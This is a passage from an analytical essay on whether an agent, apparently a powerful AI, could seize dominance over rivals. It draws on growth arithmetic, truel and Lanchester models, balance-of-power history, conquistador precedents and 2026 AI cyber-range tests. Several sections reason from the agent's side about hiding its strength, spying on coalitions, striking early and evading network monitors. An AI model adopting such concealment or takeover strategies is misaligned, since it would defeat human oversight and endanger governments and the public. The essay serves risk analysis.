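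The same plan may include some tasks where copies can replace foresight and others that still require it. An agent could use a million copies to invent a weapon in simulation, then have to build it secretly in one laboratory. To avoid detection, it would need some forecast of what inspectors look for, and perhaps of what particular neighbours and suppliers would report.

### Growing until forecasts matter less

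An agent with enough resources can prepare for several possibilities at once instead of predicting which one will occur. A commander who doesn't know which of ten bridges the enemy will use can guard all ten if he has ten times the troops that one bridge needs. He can't prepare for a whole sequence of choices this way, because ten possibilities at each of six steps make a million sequences. But he can cover only the next step, observe what the enemy does, and then prepare for the step after that. Resources therefore replace more forecasting when the agent can also respond quickly.

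An agent that starts out small would have to grow first. Suppose it has 1 per cent as many resources as all its rivals together, and its resources double every six months while theirs double every 15 years. It has to close a gap of 100 to 1, so it catches up after

log2(100) / (1/0.5 − 1/15) = 6.64 / 1.93 ≈ 3.4 years.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. Doubling every 15 years means growing about 4.7 per cent a year, whereas doubling every six months means quadrupling every year, which no national economy has ever sustained. The result depends much more on the growth rates than on the starting share.

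| Agent's starting resources, as a share of its rivals' | Agent's doubling time | Rivals' doubling time | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 months | 15 years | 3.4 |
| 0.1% | 6 months | 15 years | 5.2 |
| 1% | 1 year | 15 years | 7.1 |
| 1% | 2 years | 15 years | 15.3 |
| 1% | 6 months | 1 year | 6.6 |
| 1% | 6 months | 6 months | never |

Starting with a tenth of the resources delays the agent by less than two years, while doubling them every two years instead of every six months delays it by nearly 12. If attack took twice the resources of defence, so that the agent needed twice as much as its rivals to prevail, an agent that doubled its resources every six months would have to wait only about six months longer. The most questionable assumption is that the rivals keep growing slowly, because they would presumably copy whatever made the agent grow so fast.

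*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) is an analysis published with the research organisation Forethought. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. The argument relies on the effect that worried Buterin, in which faster than exponential growth widens a small lead, rather than on a permanent difference in growth rates. If that lasts long enough, according to Forethought, the leading country could eventually produce over 99 per cent of global output. The analysis concludes that this could happen only if the country tried hard to make it happen.

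Forethought presents this as a route to complete world domination that would need no aggression and break no international norms. As long as the leader kept growing, it wouldn't need to know what any particular rival would do. However, the analysis focuses on economics and sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene militarily to stop the leader from pulling ahead.

A commenter on the forum version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, goes further and thinks even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a large enough head start and the others neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong embargo. He thinks a lead of years would certainly be enough, and a lead of months might be. He thinks even a strong embargo might fail, depending on how much industry and raw material a country needs to start an advanced robot economy. He also argues that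 spying and leaks happen at a human pace, so they might not spread the technology quickly enough to help the others.

Others think the followers would have more time to catch up. If software improvements eventually slowed, the followers could get AI about as good as the leader's during the many more years it might take to build robots and factories.

In the 3.4-year example, the agent would have about 4 per cent of its rivals' resources after one year and 15 per cent after two. For most of that time, it would be too weak to survive an attack by all of them and growing too fast to escape attention. Rivals who waited until it reached 15 per cent would have less than a year and a half to act. The agent doesn't have to predict each government's decisions in detail, but it must correctly predict that they won't act together in time.

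### Where forecasting matters again

Faster thinking doesn't speed up construction. Suppose a project takes people four years to plan and one year to build. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster could finish the planning in a day and a half, but the building would still take a year. During that year it could revise its plans as often as it liked, but it couldn't use an unfinished factory to respond to a rival. It would therefore have to predict what it would need when it chose what to build. For agents whose plans depend on heavy construction, the adjustment cost in Millner and Heyen's model is high, even if thinking takes them almost no time.

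A delay in seeing results causes a different problem. Suppose the pinball controller learns the ball's exact position three bounces late, and each bounce adds a disturbance of up to 0.1 mm. By the time a correction takes effect, disturbances that the controller has not yet seen can add up to

0.1 × (1 + 5 + 25 + 125) = 15.6 mm.

With one more bounce of delay, the limit on the error is 78 mm. A better camera doesn't help, because its information is already out of date. Kostina and colleagues extend their result to systems with a fixed delay, so a controller can still keep the error bounded, but a limit of 78 mm is useless when the disk's radius is 20 mm. An AI that wanted to change public opinion or train loyal officials might wait years to find out whether it had succeeded, and would have to rely on forecasts in the meantime.

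Feedback is least useful when a step can't be undone. The controller that searches wider and wider ranges after a large disturbance works only because it can always try again. A pinball player can't recover a ball that has slipped past the flippers. Similarly, an agent can't learn from its mistake once people have switched off its servers or it has revealed its aims to governments able to stop it, unless the governments are slow to act or a copy survives elsewhere.

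Opponents may also deliberately make the situation harder to control. Heninger guesses that pinball designers have some ramps release extra balls to make the game chaotic again for players who have mastered it. Rivals could similarly change their codes, move their forces at random or cut the connections through which the agent observes them.

An agent trying to outgrow its rivals faces several of these problems at once. Its factories take time to build, it may not learn how other governments regard it until they act, and it may get no second chance if they attack early. It therefore needs to forecast whether they will unite against it, although a coarse forecast might be enough if states respond to a rising power in consistent ways.

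## Whether weaker parties combine against the strongest

Political scientists disagree about how consistently states respond to a rising power. Many expect weaker states to ally against the strongest one, but in many cases they have stayed out of its way or joined it. Their choice matters a great deal to an agent seeking dominance, as two simple models of conflict show.

### The three-way duel

Game theorists call a duel among three people a truel. Suppose A hits every time, B hits 80 per cent of the time and C hits 50 per cent of the time. They all fire at the same moment, round after round, until no more than one is alive, and each aims at the best shot among his living rivals. In the first round A shoots B, who is certain to die. B and C both shoot at A, who lives only if both miss, and the probability of that is

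0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

If A dies, C is the only one left. If A lives, he and C fire at each other; C always dies, and A dies half the time. Overall, C, the worst shot, survives 90 per cent of the time, A survives only 5 per cent of the time, and B never survives. In the remaining 5 per cent of cases, all three die.

B and C don't need an agreement to combine against A. If C fired at B instead, A would survive to kill C 20 per cent of the time, and C's chance of survival would fall from 90 to 80 per cent. If A fired at C first, A would face B in the second round and survive only 2 per cent of the time. B dies whichever target he chooses. None of them can gain by changing only his own target, so these choices are an equilibrium.

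A does badly because the others single him out. If everyone picked targets at random, A would survive about 29 per cent of the time, and B and C 22.5 per cent each. *Distribution of winners in truel games* reports more generally that random firing favours the best shot, but that the worst shot can become the most likely winner when all the players use their best strategies. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral give the truel as an example of a contest in which the fittest does not necessarily survive.

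Weak players can also do well by staying out of the fight. *Quantum two and three person duels* describes a version in which the players take turns and may fire into the air. C, the worst shot, goes first and fires into the air. The other two then fire at each other, and C gets the first shot at whoever is left. With the same three levels of skill, C would survive 54 per cent of the time, B 36 per cent and A 10 per cent.

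Speed changes the result. If A can fire once before the others are ready, he kills B and then exchanges shots with C. A's chance of survival rises from 5 to 50 per cent, while C's falls from 90 per cent to zero. If A can fire twice before the others fire, he always survives.

The truel greatly simplifies conflict. In it, each player knows how well the others shoot, a single bullet can remove the strongest, and the players must fight until at most one is left. If they only want to survive, and don't mind if the others do too, all three can hold their fire.

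Whether weaker parties combine also depends on who gains from defeating the strongest. In three-player chess, two players who combine against the third can usually beat him. Some versions discourage this by giving the win to whoever delivers the first checkmate, so that both other players lose. A player who helps attack the leader may then help his partner win instead. Similarly, a company or government that suffers losses in opposing a powerful AI may leave a rival better off than itself, as B does for C in the truel.

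### Arriving together

In the truel, one lucky shot is enough to kill the strongest player. The other model describes a longer fight in which each side wears the other down. The engineer Frederick Lanchester and the Russian M. Osipov worked it out independently during the First World War. It assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit, as soldiers with long-range weapons often can. If the agent has x units of effectiveness a, and its opponents have y units of effectiveness b, their losses are

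dx/dt = −b × y and dy/dt = −a × x.

Under Lanchester's square law, a side's fighting strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its number of units. As the fight goes on, the two sides' strengths, a × x² and b × y², shrink by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes and the side with the greater strength wins.

Suppose an agent has 500 units, its opponents have 1,000 between them, and each of the agent's units is four times as effective as one of theirs. The agent's strength is 4 × 500², or one million. If the opponents fight together, their strength is 1,000², also one million, and the two sides destroy each other.

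Now suppose that the same 1,000 opponents come in two groups of 500, and the agent finishes fighting one group before the other arrives. Each group has a strength of only 250,000. After the first fight the agent has

√((1,000,000 − 250,000) / 4) ≈ 433 units,

and after the second it has

√((750,000 − 250,000) / 4) ≈ 354 units.

It has destroyed all 1,000 opponents and kept about 70 per cent of its own force. If they had come in ten groups of 100, it would have kept about 474 units, or 95 per cent.

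Unity matters less when units fight one against one, as in hand-to-hand combat. Under Lanchester's linear law, which describes such fighting, strength is proportional to the number of units, not its square. The agent then has a strength of 2,000 against its opponents' 1,000, and finishes with 250 units whether they arrive together or separately. It isn't obvious whether the linear or the square law would better describe a conflict over computer networks or markets. A thousand defenders who each guard their own server and can't help one another resemble the hand-to-hand case more than a thousand who can all act against the attacker's servers at once.

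Where the square law holds, numbers matter more than quality. An agent facing a united coalition ten times as numerous needs units a hundred times as effective to match it. Doubling its number of copies helps as much as making each copy four times as effective. An AI that thinks faster but has few machines to act with could therefore be weaker than one would expect from its speed, at least against opponents who combine.

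Long before the equations existed, the Prussian general and military theorist Carl von Clausewitz suspected something similar. He thought that even the most talented general in the Europe of his day would find it very hard to beat an enemy twice as strong. The equations assume that both sides fight to the end without reinforcements, and they leave out surprise, supplies and morale. They are useful here mainly for distinguishing the total number of opponents an agent has from the number it faces at once. In both models, the same opponents can stop the agent or lose to it, depending on whether they act together and in time.

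### Crowds against chess champions

Opponents who share a goal still have to coordinate. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then generally considered the world chess champion, played one game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join the other side. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They had about a day to vote on each move, and the team played the move with the most votes, even if it didn't have a majority. The organisers feared that Kasparov would win easily, as Anatoly Karpov had against a crowd of voters in 1996, so they recruited four teenage players to recommend moves and opened a bulletin board for discussion.

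The team grew stronger once Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, began organising its work. On the tenth move she suggested a queen move that appeared in no recorded game, and 53 per cent voted for it. She then kept a tree of all the analysis people posted, updating it as others found flaws, so that team members did not duplicate each other's work. Players much stronger than her started sending her their ideas. The team followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, although two of those votes were decided by less than one percentage point.

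Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. The team made the losing mistake on move 54, when it again followed Krush's advice. Étienne Bacrot, another of the teenage advisers, had recommended a different move, which later analysis proved would have drawn. On move 58 Krush's advice arrived late because of an email mix-up, and voters chose a weaker move by 49 per cent to 44, though the game was already lost. The organisers also had to throw out the results of one vote because of ballot stuffing. Relying on Krush to organise its play had made the crowd much better, but it also left the crowd exposed to her errors and delays.

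After the game, Kasparov revealed that he had been reading the team's discussions, so he knew many of his opponents' plans without having to predict them. He said he had still spent more time analysing this game than any other he had played.

Magnus Carlsen did less well in 2025 against an even larger crowd, which held him to a draw. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that more than 143,000 people joined the team and cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves. That is roughly 16,000 votes a move, or about one for every nine members. They played a version of chess that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start, which makes memorised openings much less useful. The game lasted six and a half weeks, according to Michigan Public (2025).

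The crowd nearly lost the game on the fifth move, when 35 per cent voted for a bishop move that would have lost a piece. A sound alternative beat it by only 700 votes. Dane Mattson, one of five coaches who provided analysis, said the team became better organised as the game went on. Members looked for moves that could lose them the game, worked out Carlsen's reasonable options in advance and united around a reply to each. They also kept exchanging pieces. Carlsen thought he had been slightly better early on, but said that afterwards "they didn't give me a single chance". The team forced a draw by repeating the position.

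These are only two games, but others had similar results. Paul notes in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that Viswanathan Anand beat a crowd of around 70,000 in 2024 and that Carlsen beat a Norwegian crowd in 2014. Carlsen also drew with an online crowd in 2002, when he was 11. Counting Karpov's game, the single player won four of these six games and drew the other two.

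The crowds never won, but a draw is enough to deny an agent strategic dominance. However, the crowds had advantages a political coalition would lack. Everyone knew who the opponent was, nobody could gain by changing sides, and the opponent had to wait while the crowd voted.

### What states have done

States that combine, unlike a crowd playing chess together, contribute more than advice, but their interests differ. Kenneth Waltz, a leading balance-of-power theorist, still expected them to combine against the strongest. In a passage that *Bandwagoning for Profit* cites, he wrote that too much power in one state's hands "elicits the opposition of others". Experienced players of the board game Diplomacy often combine against a leader too. The rival view is that states frequently join the stronger side, which political scientists call bandwagoning.

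The most useful test for this question is Levy and Thompson's *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), which compares two systems of states over the past five centuries. In the European system, great powers competed for territory on the continent. In the global maritime system, the leading power relied on its navy and overseas trade. Levy and Thompson examined how often great powers formed coalitions against the leader in each system and, in the maritime system, how often they allied with the leader.

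Coalitions against a would-be dominant power were frequent in Europe but much less frequent in the maritime system. As power there became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, the opposite of what a simple balancing theory predicts. States also formed more and larger alliances with the leading sea power than against it.

Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to the leaders' aims. A sea power cares more about access to markets than about taking other great powers' territory, so it threatens them less. Alternatively, once one power is far enough ahead, opposition may come to seem hopeless, and each weaker state then has more to gain from the leader's favour than from resisting. If the leader's aims matter most, an AI that seemed to want only trade might meet little resistance, but one that started seizing territory would face a coalition. If weaker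 states give up because opposition seems hopeless, even open aggression by an AI might not unite them.

Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, summarise their earlier finding that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that approached dominance in Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers. A coalition that waits until the leader is close to dominance may still have years to act against a country whose economy grows slowly, but it might have only months against an AI that doubles its resources every six months.

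Europe is also an unusual place to look for balancing. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) presents eight case studies of other international systems, spanning more than 2,000 years, and finds no general tendency towards balance. A balance lasted in some cases, but in others one state came to dominate the whole system. Eight cases are too few, and differ in too many ways besides the distribution of power, to estimate how likely either outcome is. But they are strong evidence against assuming that weaker states will automatically form a coalition.

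*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) reviews four books on the subject and similarly concludes that the evidence in them contradicts the stronger versions of the theory. According to the paper, a weak version is still defensible, in which the pressures Waltz described exist but don't necessarily produce the results he predicted.

States can try to balance against the strongest power and still fail for a long time, as they did against Revolutionary and Napoleonic France. France's enemies formed seven coalitions between 1792 and 1815, and France defeated the first five. Several times it beat one member or pushed it into a separate peace before the others could fight at full strength, much as Lanchester's agent beats two groups in turn. In 1814 Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia promised one another not to make peace separately, and France lost within weeks, after more than 20 years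 of fighting. An AI's opponents might not be able to form a second coalition if their first one failed.

### Conquest by a few hundred men

If coalitions often fail to form, an agent might not need more power than everyone else combined. Daniel Kokotajlo has argued this from the careers of Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque. In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he argues against what he describes as a simplistic model of military takeover, in which an entity must either start with a large share of the world's power or grow much faster than everyone else until it can defeat all of them together.

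Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque each started with far fewer resources than the region he attacked. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took the Aztec capital within about two years. Pizarro had fewer than 200 men when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532. Afonso usually commanded about a thousand European soldiers. He planned to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean so that Portugal could control the trade passing through them, and he had largely done so by 1513. Portugal was a tiny country with no obvious technological advantage over India, China or the Middle East.

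Critics reply that disease explains much of the Spanish success. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed a large part of its population before the final siege. An epidemic had probably also killed the previous Inca emperor, and two of the emperor's sons had just fought a civil war when Pizarro arrived. An AI could use disease as a weapon, but the conquests would then be a precedent for biological weapons, not for cunning or superior tactics. Kokotajlo answers that disease did not help Afonso, since the Portuguese did not set off such epidemics in Asia. This is a good answer for the Indian Ocean ports, but it leaves open how Cortés and Pizarro would have fared without the epidemics.

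The other objection is that local allies did most of the fighting. By Kokotajlo's own figure, native allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army during the war with the Aztecs. So the 500 Spaniards joined, and largely led, one part of the region in a war against another, rather than defeating the whole region by themselves. Kokotajlo sees this as part of the danger, because an agent can very quickly turn the people it meets into soldiers. Soon after the Aztecs fell, Cortés was sending armies of native soldiers against neighbouring peoples.

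The conquests refute the claim that a would-be conqueror must begin with more resources than everybody else, but they don't show that a small force can defeat a united opponent. The peoples who joined Cortés did combine against the strongest power they knew, the Aztec empire. They apparently judged that a few hundred strangers were the smaller threat. Governments that saw each other as their main rivals could make the same mistake with an AI that offered to help them.

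The Indian Ocean case is less clear, because rulers there did recognise the Portuguese as a threat. In 1509 a fleet from Egypt, Gujarat and Calicut fought them near the port of Diu. Portugal's enemies had at least partly combined, but they still lost to its superior ships and guns. However, the Portuguese mainly wanted ports and control of trade. They did not conquer the great land empires around the ocean, so Afonso's success falls well short of dominance over everyone there.

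All three cases are also famous successes. Estimating how often small forces prevail would require counting the failed expeditions too, and Kokotajlo gives no such estimate. His argument requires only that such conquests be possible, and the three cases show that they are. It is much harder to say how often an AI could repeat them. Pizarro seized the Inca emperor much as Cortés had seized the Aztec ruler Moctezuma thirteen years earlier, and the Incas seem never to have heard about Moctezuma's capture. News travels faster now, so the same trick might not work openly on two countries in turn, though there would be little news to spread if an AI acted in secret.

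### What the strongest has to foresee

The conquistadors succeeded partly because they understood, at least roughly, who hated whom. An agent too weak to defeat all its opponents at once would need some such knowledge to stop them from combining against it. The truel provides a way to calculate how much such knowledge helps.

Suppose A offers B a truce for one round. A will shoot C, and B will hold his fire. C still shoots at A and hits him half the time. If B keeps the bargain, A's chance of surviving the whole contest doubles from 5 to 10 per cent, and B's rises from zero to 50. But B does even better by taking advantage of the offer and shooting A. B then survives 90 per cent of the time and A only 2 per cent. If q is the probability that B keeps his word, the offer is worth making when

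0.10 × q + 0.02 × (1 − q) > 0.05,

which means that q must be above 37.5 per cent. A doesn't have to know what B will do, only whether people in B's position keep such promises often enough. This is coarse prediction, but a mistake is costly. A worst-case planner would assume that B will cheat and would never make the offer.

Hiding one's strength is worth far more. Suppose B and C believe that A is the worst shot. They fire at each other while A shoots B. Nobody fires at A in the first round, B dies, and C survives only if B misses him. In that case A and C exchange shots. A's chance of survival is

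0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9,

which is exactly the chance that C had when everyone knew how well the others could shoot.

Outside the model, an agent that wants to hide must know what would alarm the others. The finding that European powers opposed a land power only as it approached dominance suggests a rough rule of staying visibly below that level. But the agent might not know whether governments cared about its use of computing power, its income or its influence over officials. It also has to hide from nearly everyone, because one observer who sees through the concealment can warn the rest. If some of the rivals are AIs, whether they would warn the others depends on whose side they take.

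An agent may get some of this knowledge by spying. Kasparov did not need a theory of how 50,000 strangers would vote because he could read their arguments before they voted. Political coalitions also have to discuss their plans, and an AI that could read their messages would learn a lot about particular decisions without inferring them from past behaviour. Its opponents can prevent this by meeting in private, but secrecy makes it harder to recruit members quickly.

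The remaining possibility is to strike before a coalition forms. An agent that waits may grow stronger, but it also gives its rivals more time to unite. Take the earlier example of an agent that starts with 1 per cent of its rivals' resources and catches up after 3.4 years, or about 41 months. If the rivals have a 5 per cent chance of uniting in any given month, the chance that they are still divided when it catches up is

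0.95^41 ≈ 12 per cent.

If the monthly chance is 1 per cent, the figure is about 66 per cent. To choose between waiting and striking, the agent needs a fair estimate of the monthly chance, but it does not need to know which government will act first or on what date. It must also judge whether an early strike would frighten the survivors into submission or unite them. States have done both in the past, but no past case involved a rival that could copy itself.

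## Whether defenders keep an advantage over a faster attacker

What an early strike can achieve depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defence. If defence is cheap, even a divided coalition may survive the first attack and organise afterwards. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that the balance depends on how much both sides are spending, as well as on the weapon and the period. In several kinds of conflict, they expect extra spending to help the attacker at first and the defender later. This matters for AI because either side could use cheap copies of an AI that programs well to search for weaknesses on a scale no human team could afford.

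### Ten flaws

Their simplest example concerns software. Security researchers use the name "zero day" for a flaw that an attacker has found and the developers haven't. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defenders find D, each at random, and the defenders fix every flaw they find. The attacker can then expect to know of

A × (N − D) / N

flaws that still work. If there are ten flaws and each side finds five, that is 5 × 5 / 10, or 2.5. Other levels of equal effort give these results:

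| Flaws each side finds, out of ten | Working flaws the attacker knows of, on average | Chance that it knows of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

At first the two sides seldom find the same flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws to use. Once both sides have found more than half of the flaws, the defenders have already fixed most of what the attacker finds. When the defenders have found all ten, even a very clever attacker has none left to use. But an attacker often needs only one flaw to get in, and the defenders reduce its chance of having one very little until they have found nearly all of them.

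The effort an attack takes follows the same curve. To expect one working flaw, the attacker has to find about 1.1 flaws if the defenders have found one, 2 if they have found five, and all 10 if they have found nine. The ratio of flaws the attacker must find to flaws the defenders have found therefore falls from 1.1 to 0.4, then rises back to 1.1. A single number for the offence-defence balance, as in the earlier inequality for whether an agent can beat a coalition, describes the balance only at one moment.

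In the model, the flaws one side finds are independent of those the other finds. Research on human flaw-hunters gives this assumption some support, though Garfinkel and Dafoe call that research inconclusive. AI tools may overlap more, since two copies of an AI model will probably notice the same flaws, and overlap helps the defenders. If both sides found the easiest flaws first and in the same order, an attacker who matched the defenders' effort would find no flaws they had missed, however much effort both made. The attacker would need a better AI model or a longer search to find such flaws.

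The model also treats the search as a single round, which hides the effect of speed. Suppose both sides start on the same day and the attacker searches twice as fast. When it has found all ten flaws, the defenders have found five, so it can exploit the other five. If it waits until the defenders have found all ten, it can exploit none. Speed gives the attacker a period in which to do damage, but that period ends unless developers add new flaws faster than the defenders can find them.

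Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find before the attacker can use them. If they fix only 40 per cent in time, the attacker still has six working flaws when both sides have found all ten. If they fix half or fewer in time, more searching by both sides keeps helping the attacker and never reaches the phase that favours defence.

### Simulated attacks in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can attack simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average, compared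 with 16 for the next best model.

By May, a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The difference between three and six successes could be luck, but the newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It did so in 3 of 10 runs.

These ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and setting off alerts carried no penalty for the models. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to.

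More computing power helps the attacker, though with diminishing returns. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind the ranges, found that each tenfold increase in the computing power a model used during the attack brought roughly the same further progress, with no sign of this trend levelling off.

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 completed runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had expected no public model to solve it in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

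Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team or AI to respond to an intrusion. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network was smaller and simpler than most real ones, and a mistake in the setup let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, said the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

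Alias Robotics' *Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026) reports tests in which the attackers' success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero when an AI defended the network in real time. This is weak evidence that active defence helps, because it comes from a press release by a company that develops such defences and the number of runs is not given. The release dates from April, months before the Astra models came out, so it provides no evidence about how Astra would fare against this defence.

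As a rough calculation, suppose defenders have a 10 per cent chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, and an intrusion of that length would escape notice about 1 per cent of the time. That rises to 20 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours, and to 57 per cent for its fastest run of 5.3 hours. In this example the attacker gains a great deal from speed without learning anything about the defenders. But defenders can also get faster. If AI monitoring raised their hourly chance to 30 per cent, even the 5.3-hour intrusion would escape notice only 15 per cent of the time.

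The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is evidence that many agents can do real damage outside a test and that defenders respond. The consultancy Booz Allen (2026) cites the incident as a sign of how far AI attacks have come.

### What defenders did with a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which let organisations that secure critical software use its Mythos models. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that these organisations had found at least 129,000 verified flaws by July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found about 5,500 more by October. Over 33,000 of the flaws were of high or critical severity.

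Repairs have been much slower. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches. If each patch fixed one flaw, about 7 per cent of the flaws found have been fixed. At that rate, the defenders would need about seven years to fix all the flaws they found in those six months, or nearly two years to fix only the most serious ones. The figures come from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher.

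*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, examines a different count, Anthropic's ledger of its own findings. It reports that by November the ledger held 37,966 findings, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Some of the reports were useless. Anthropic had marked 1,654 as duplicates and withdrawn 419, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. The ledger may lag behind actual repairs, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain.

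On either count, defenders have fixed far fewer than half of the flaws they found. If attackers were finding the same flaws at the same pace, then under the ten-flaw model more searching would only help the attacker. That doesn't seem to have happened yet. VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had used. But most of the others in the ledger are still secret, which protects them only until someone else searches with an equally good model.

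That may not take long. AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

Defenders can protect against flaws they haven't found by putting code out of the attacker's reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic used Claude to look for unnecessary exposure in 25 open-source projects. One was OpenSSH, a program for secure remote access. Its developers responded with a version in which users who haven't logged in can no longer reach about 20 per cent of the code. Any flaws in that code, including those nobody had found, became much harder to exploit. This reduces N in the model.

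Nobody is close to finding every flaw. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded on 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest tier. Defenders who rely on Astra will therefore miss some flaws that a better model could find, and they would be most exposed if an attacker got that model first.

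### Domains that are slower to repair

Software favours defenders because, as Buterin points out, one repair can serve every user. Haigh now advises organisations to patch exposed systems within hours, not days. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also advises taking old systems offline if they can't be patched. This is easier with a forgotten web server than with equipment a power company needs to supply electricity. If an attack destroys a large transformer, a replacement may take more than a year to arrive.

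Vaccines are slow too. The first ones against Covid-19 took a record eleven months or so from the publication of the virus's genome to approval. Institutions vary more in speed. A government can ban flights in a day, but it may need years to pass a law, train inspectors and persuade people to trust them. In all these cases, faster thinking would shorten only the planning, for the defenders as well as the attacker.

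Extra spending doesn't always favour defenders, even in the long run. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect it to do so eventually where defenders can cover every route an attack might take, and where full cover at any point stops the attack there. Other conflicts might follow the same pattern for other reasons, but missile defence probably doesn't, because full cover seems out of reach. If defenders fire one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, then on average 2 missiles out of 10 get through. If both sides fire ten times as many, 20 get through. Interceptors would get in one another's way if defenders tried to fill the sky with them.

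Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. Part of the policy defence is to limit which biological AI tools people can get, for example by leaving dangerous data out of the training of open-weight protein models. In October 2026 AISI reported that this was effective, but that further training might undo it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so a mistake in this policy is much harder to correct than a flaw in a web browser. General measures against disease, such as the cleaner air that Buterin recommends, don't depend on predicting a particular germ, but equipping every building would take years.

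The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok is less worried. As *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* summarises his case, attack and defence have both become far more powerful in computing and biology over the past century without much change in the balance between them, and he predicts that the same might happen with AI. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects to one piece of his evidence, a long-run graph of deaths in conflict, because deaths don't measure the balance. If attack became much easier, for example, some countries might surrender without a fight, and deaths would fall. A balance that holds over a century could also strongly favour attackers for a few months, which might be long enough for an agent that needs to win only once.

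### How much the attacker has to predict

An agent searching for software flaws hardly needs to predict people. It can test programs on its own computers, and what it finds depends on the code rather than on the developers' future decisions. Many copies of the agent can try independent routes. The agent does need a rough idea of how long a flaw is likely to stay open, but it could estimate that from average repair times.

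In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion, surprise helps the attacker when the defenders have too few soldiers to guard every point. Suppose a front has ten points, each side can use at most 1,000 soldiers at any one point, and each defender can stop two attackers. With 2,000 soldiers a side, the defenders don't know where the attack will come, so they put 200 at each point. The attacker sends 1,000 to each of two points, loses 400 at each, and gets 1,200 through. With 5,000 a side, the defenders can put 500 at each point and nobody gets through. The 2,000 defenders could also have stopped the attack if they had found out where it was coming, since 1,000 at each of the two points would have been more than enough.

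In this model the attacker only has to keep the defenders from predicting which two points it will choose. It can do that by picking them at random, without predicting anything itself. Real attackers usually have to do more, because defenders see their preparations. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies ran a long disinformation campaign to make the German army spread its troops among several possible landing sites. Such a deception depends on predicting what the enemy will believe, which may include predicting how particular commanders will think.

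A network attack outside the laboratory would fall somewhere in between. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would also have to get into the network, then avoid or outpace anyone monitoring it. Outpacing them depends on speed, but avoiding them requires some idea of what they look for, and an agent could learn much of that from public manuals and practice on simulated defenders. This is still coarse prediction, although a mistake would hurt the attacker more than it would in a search for flaws.

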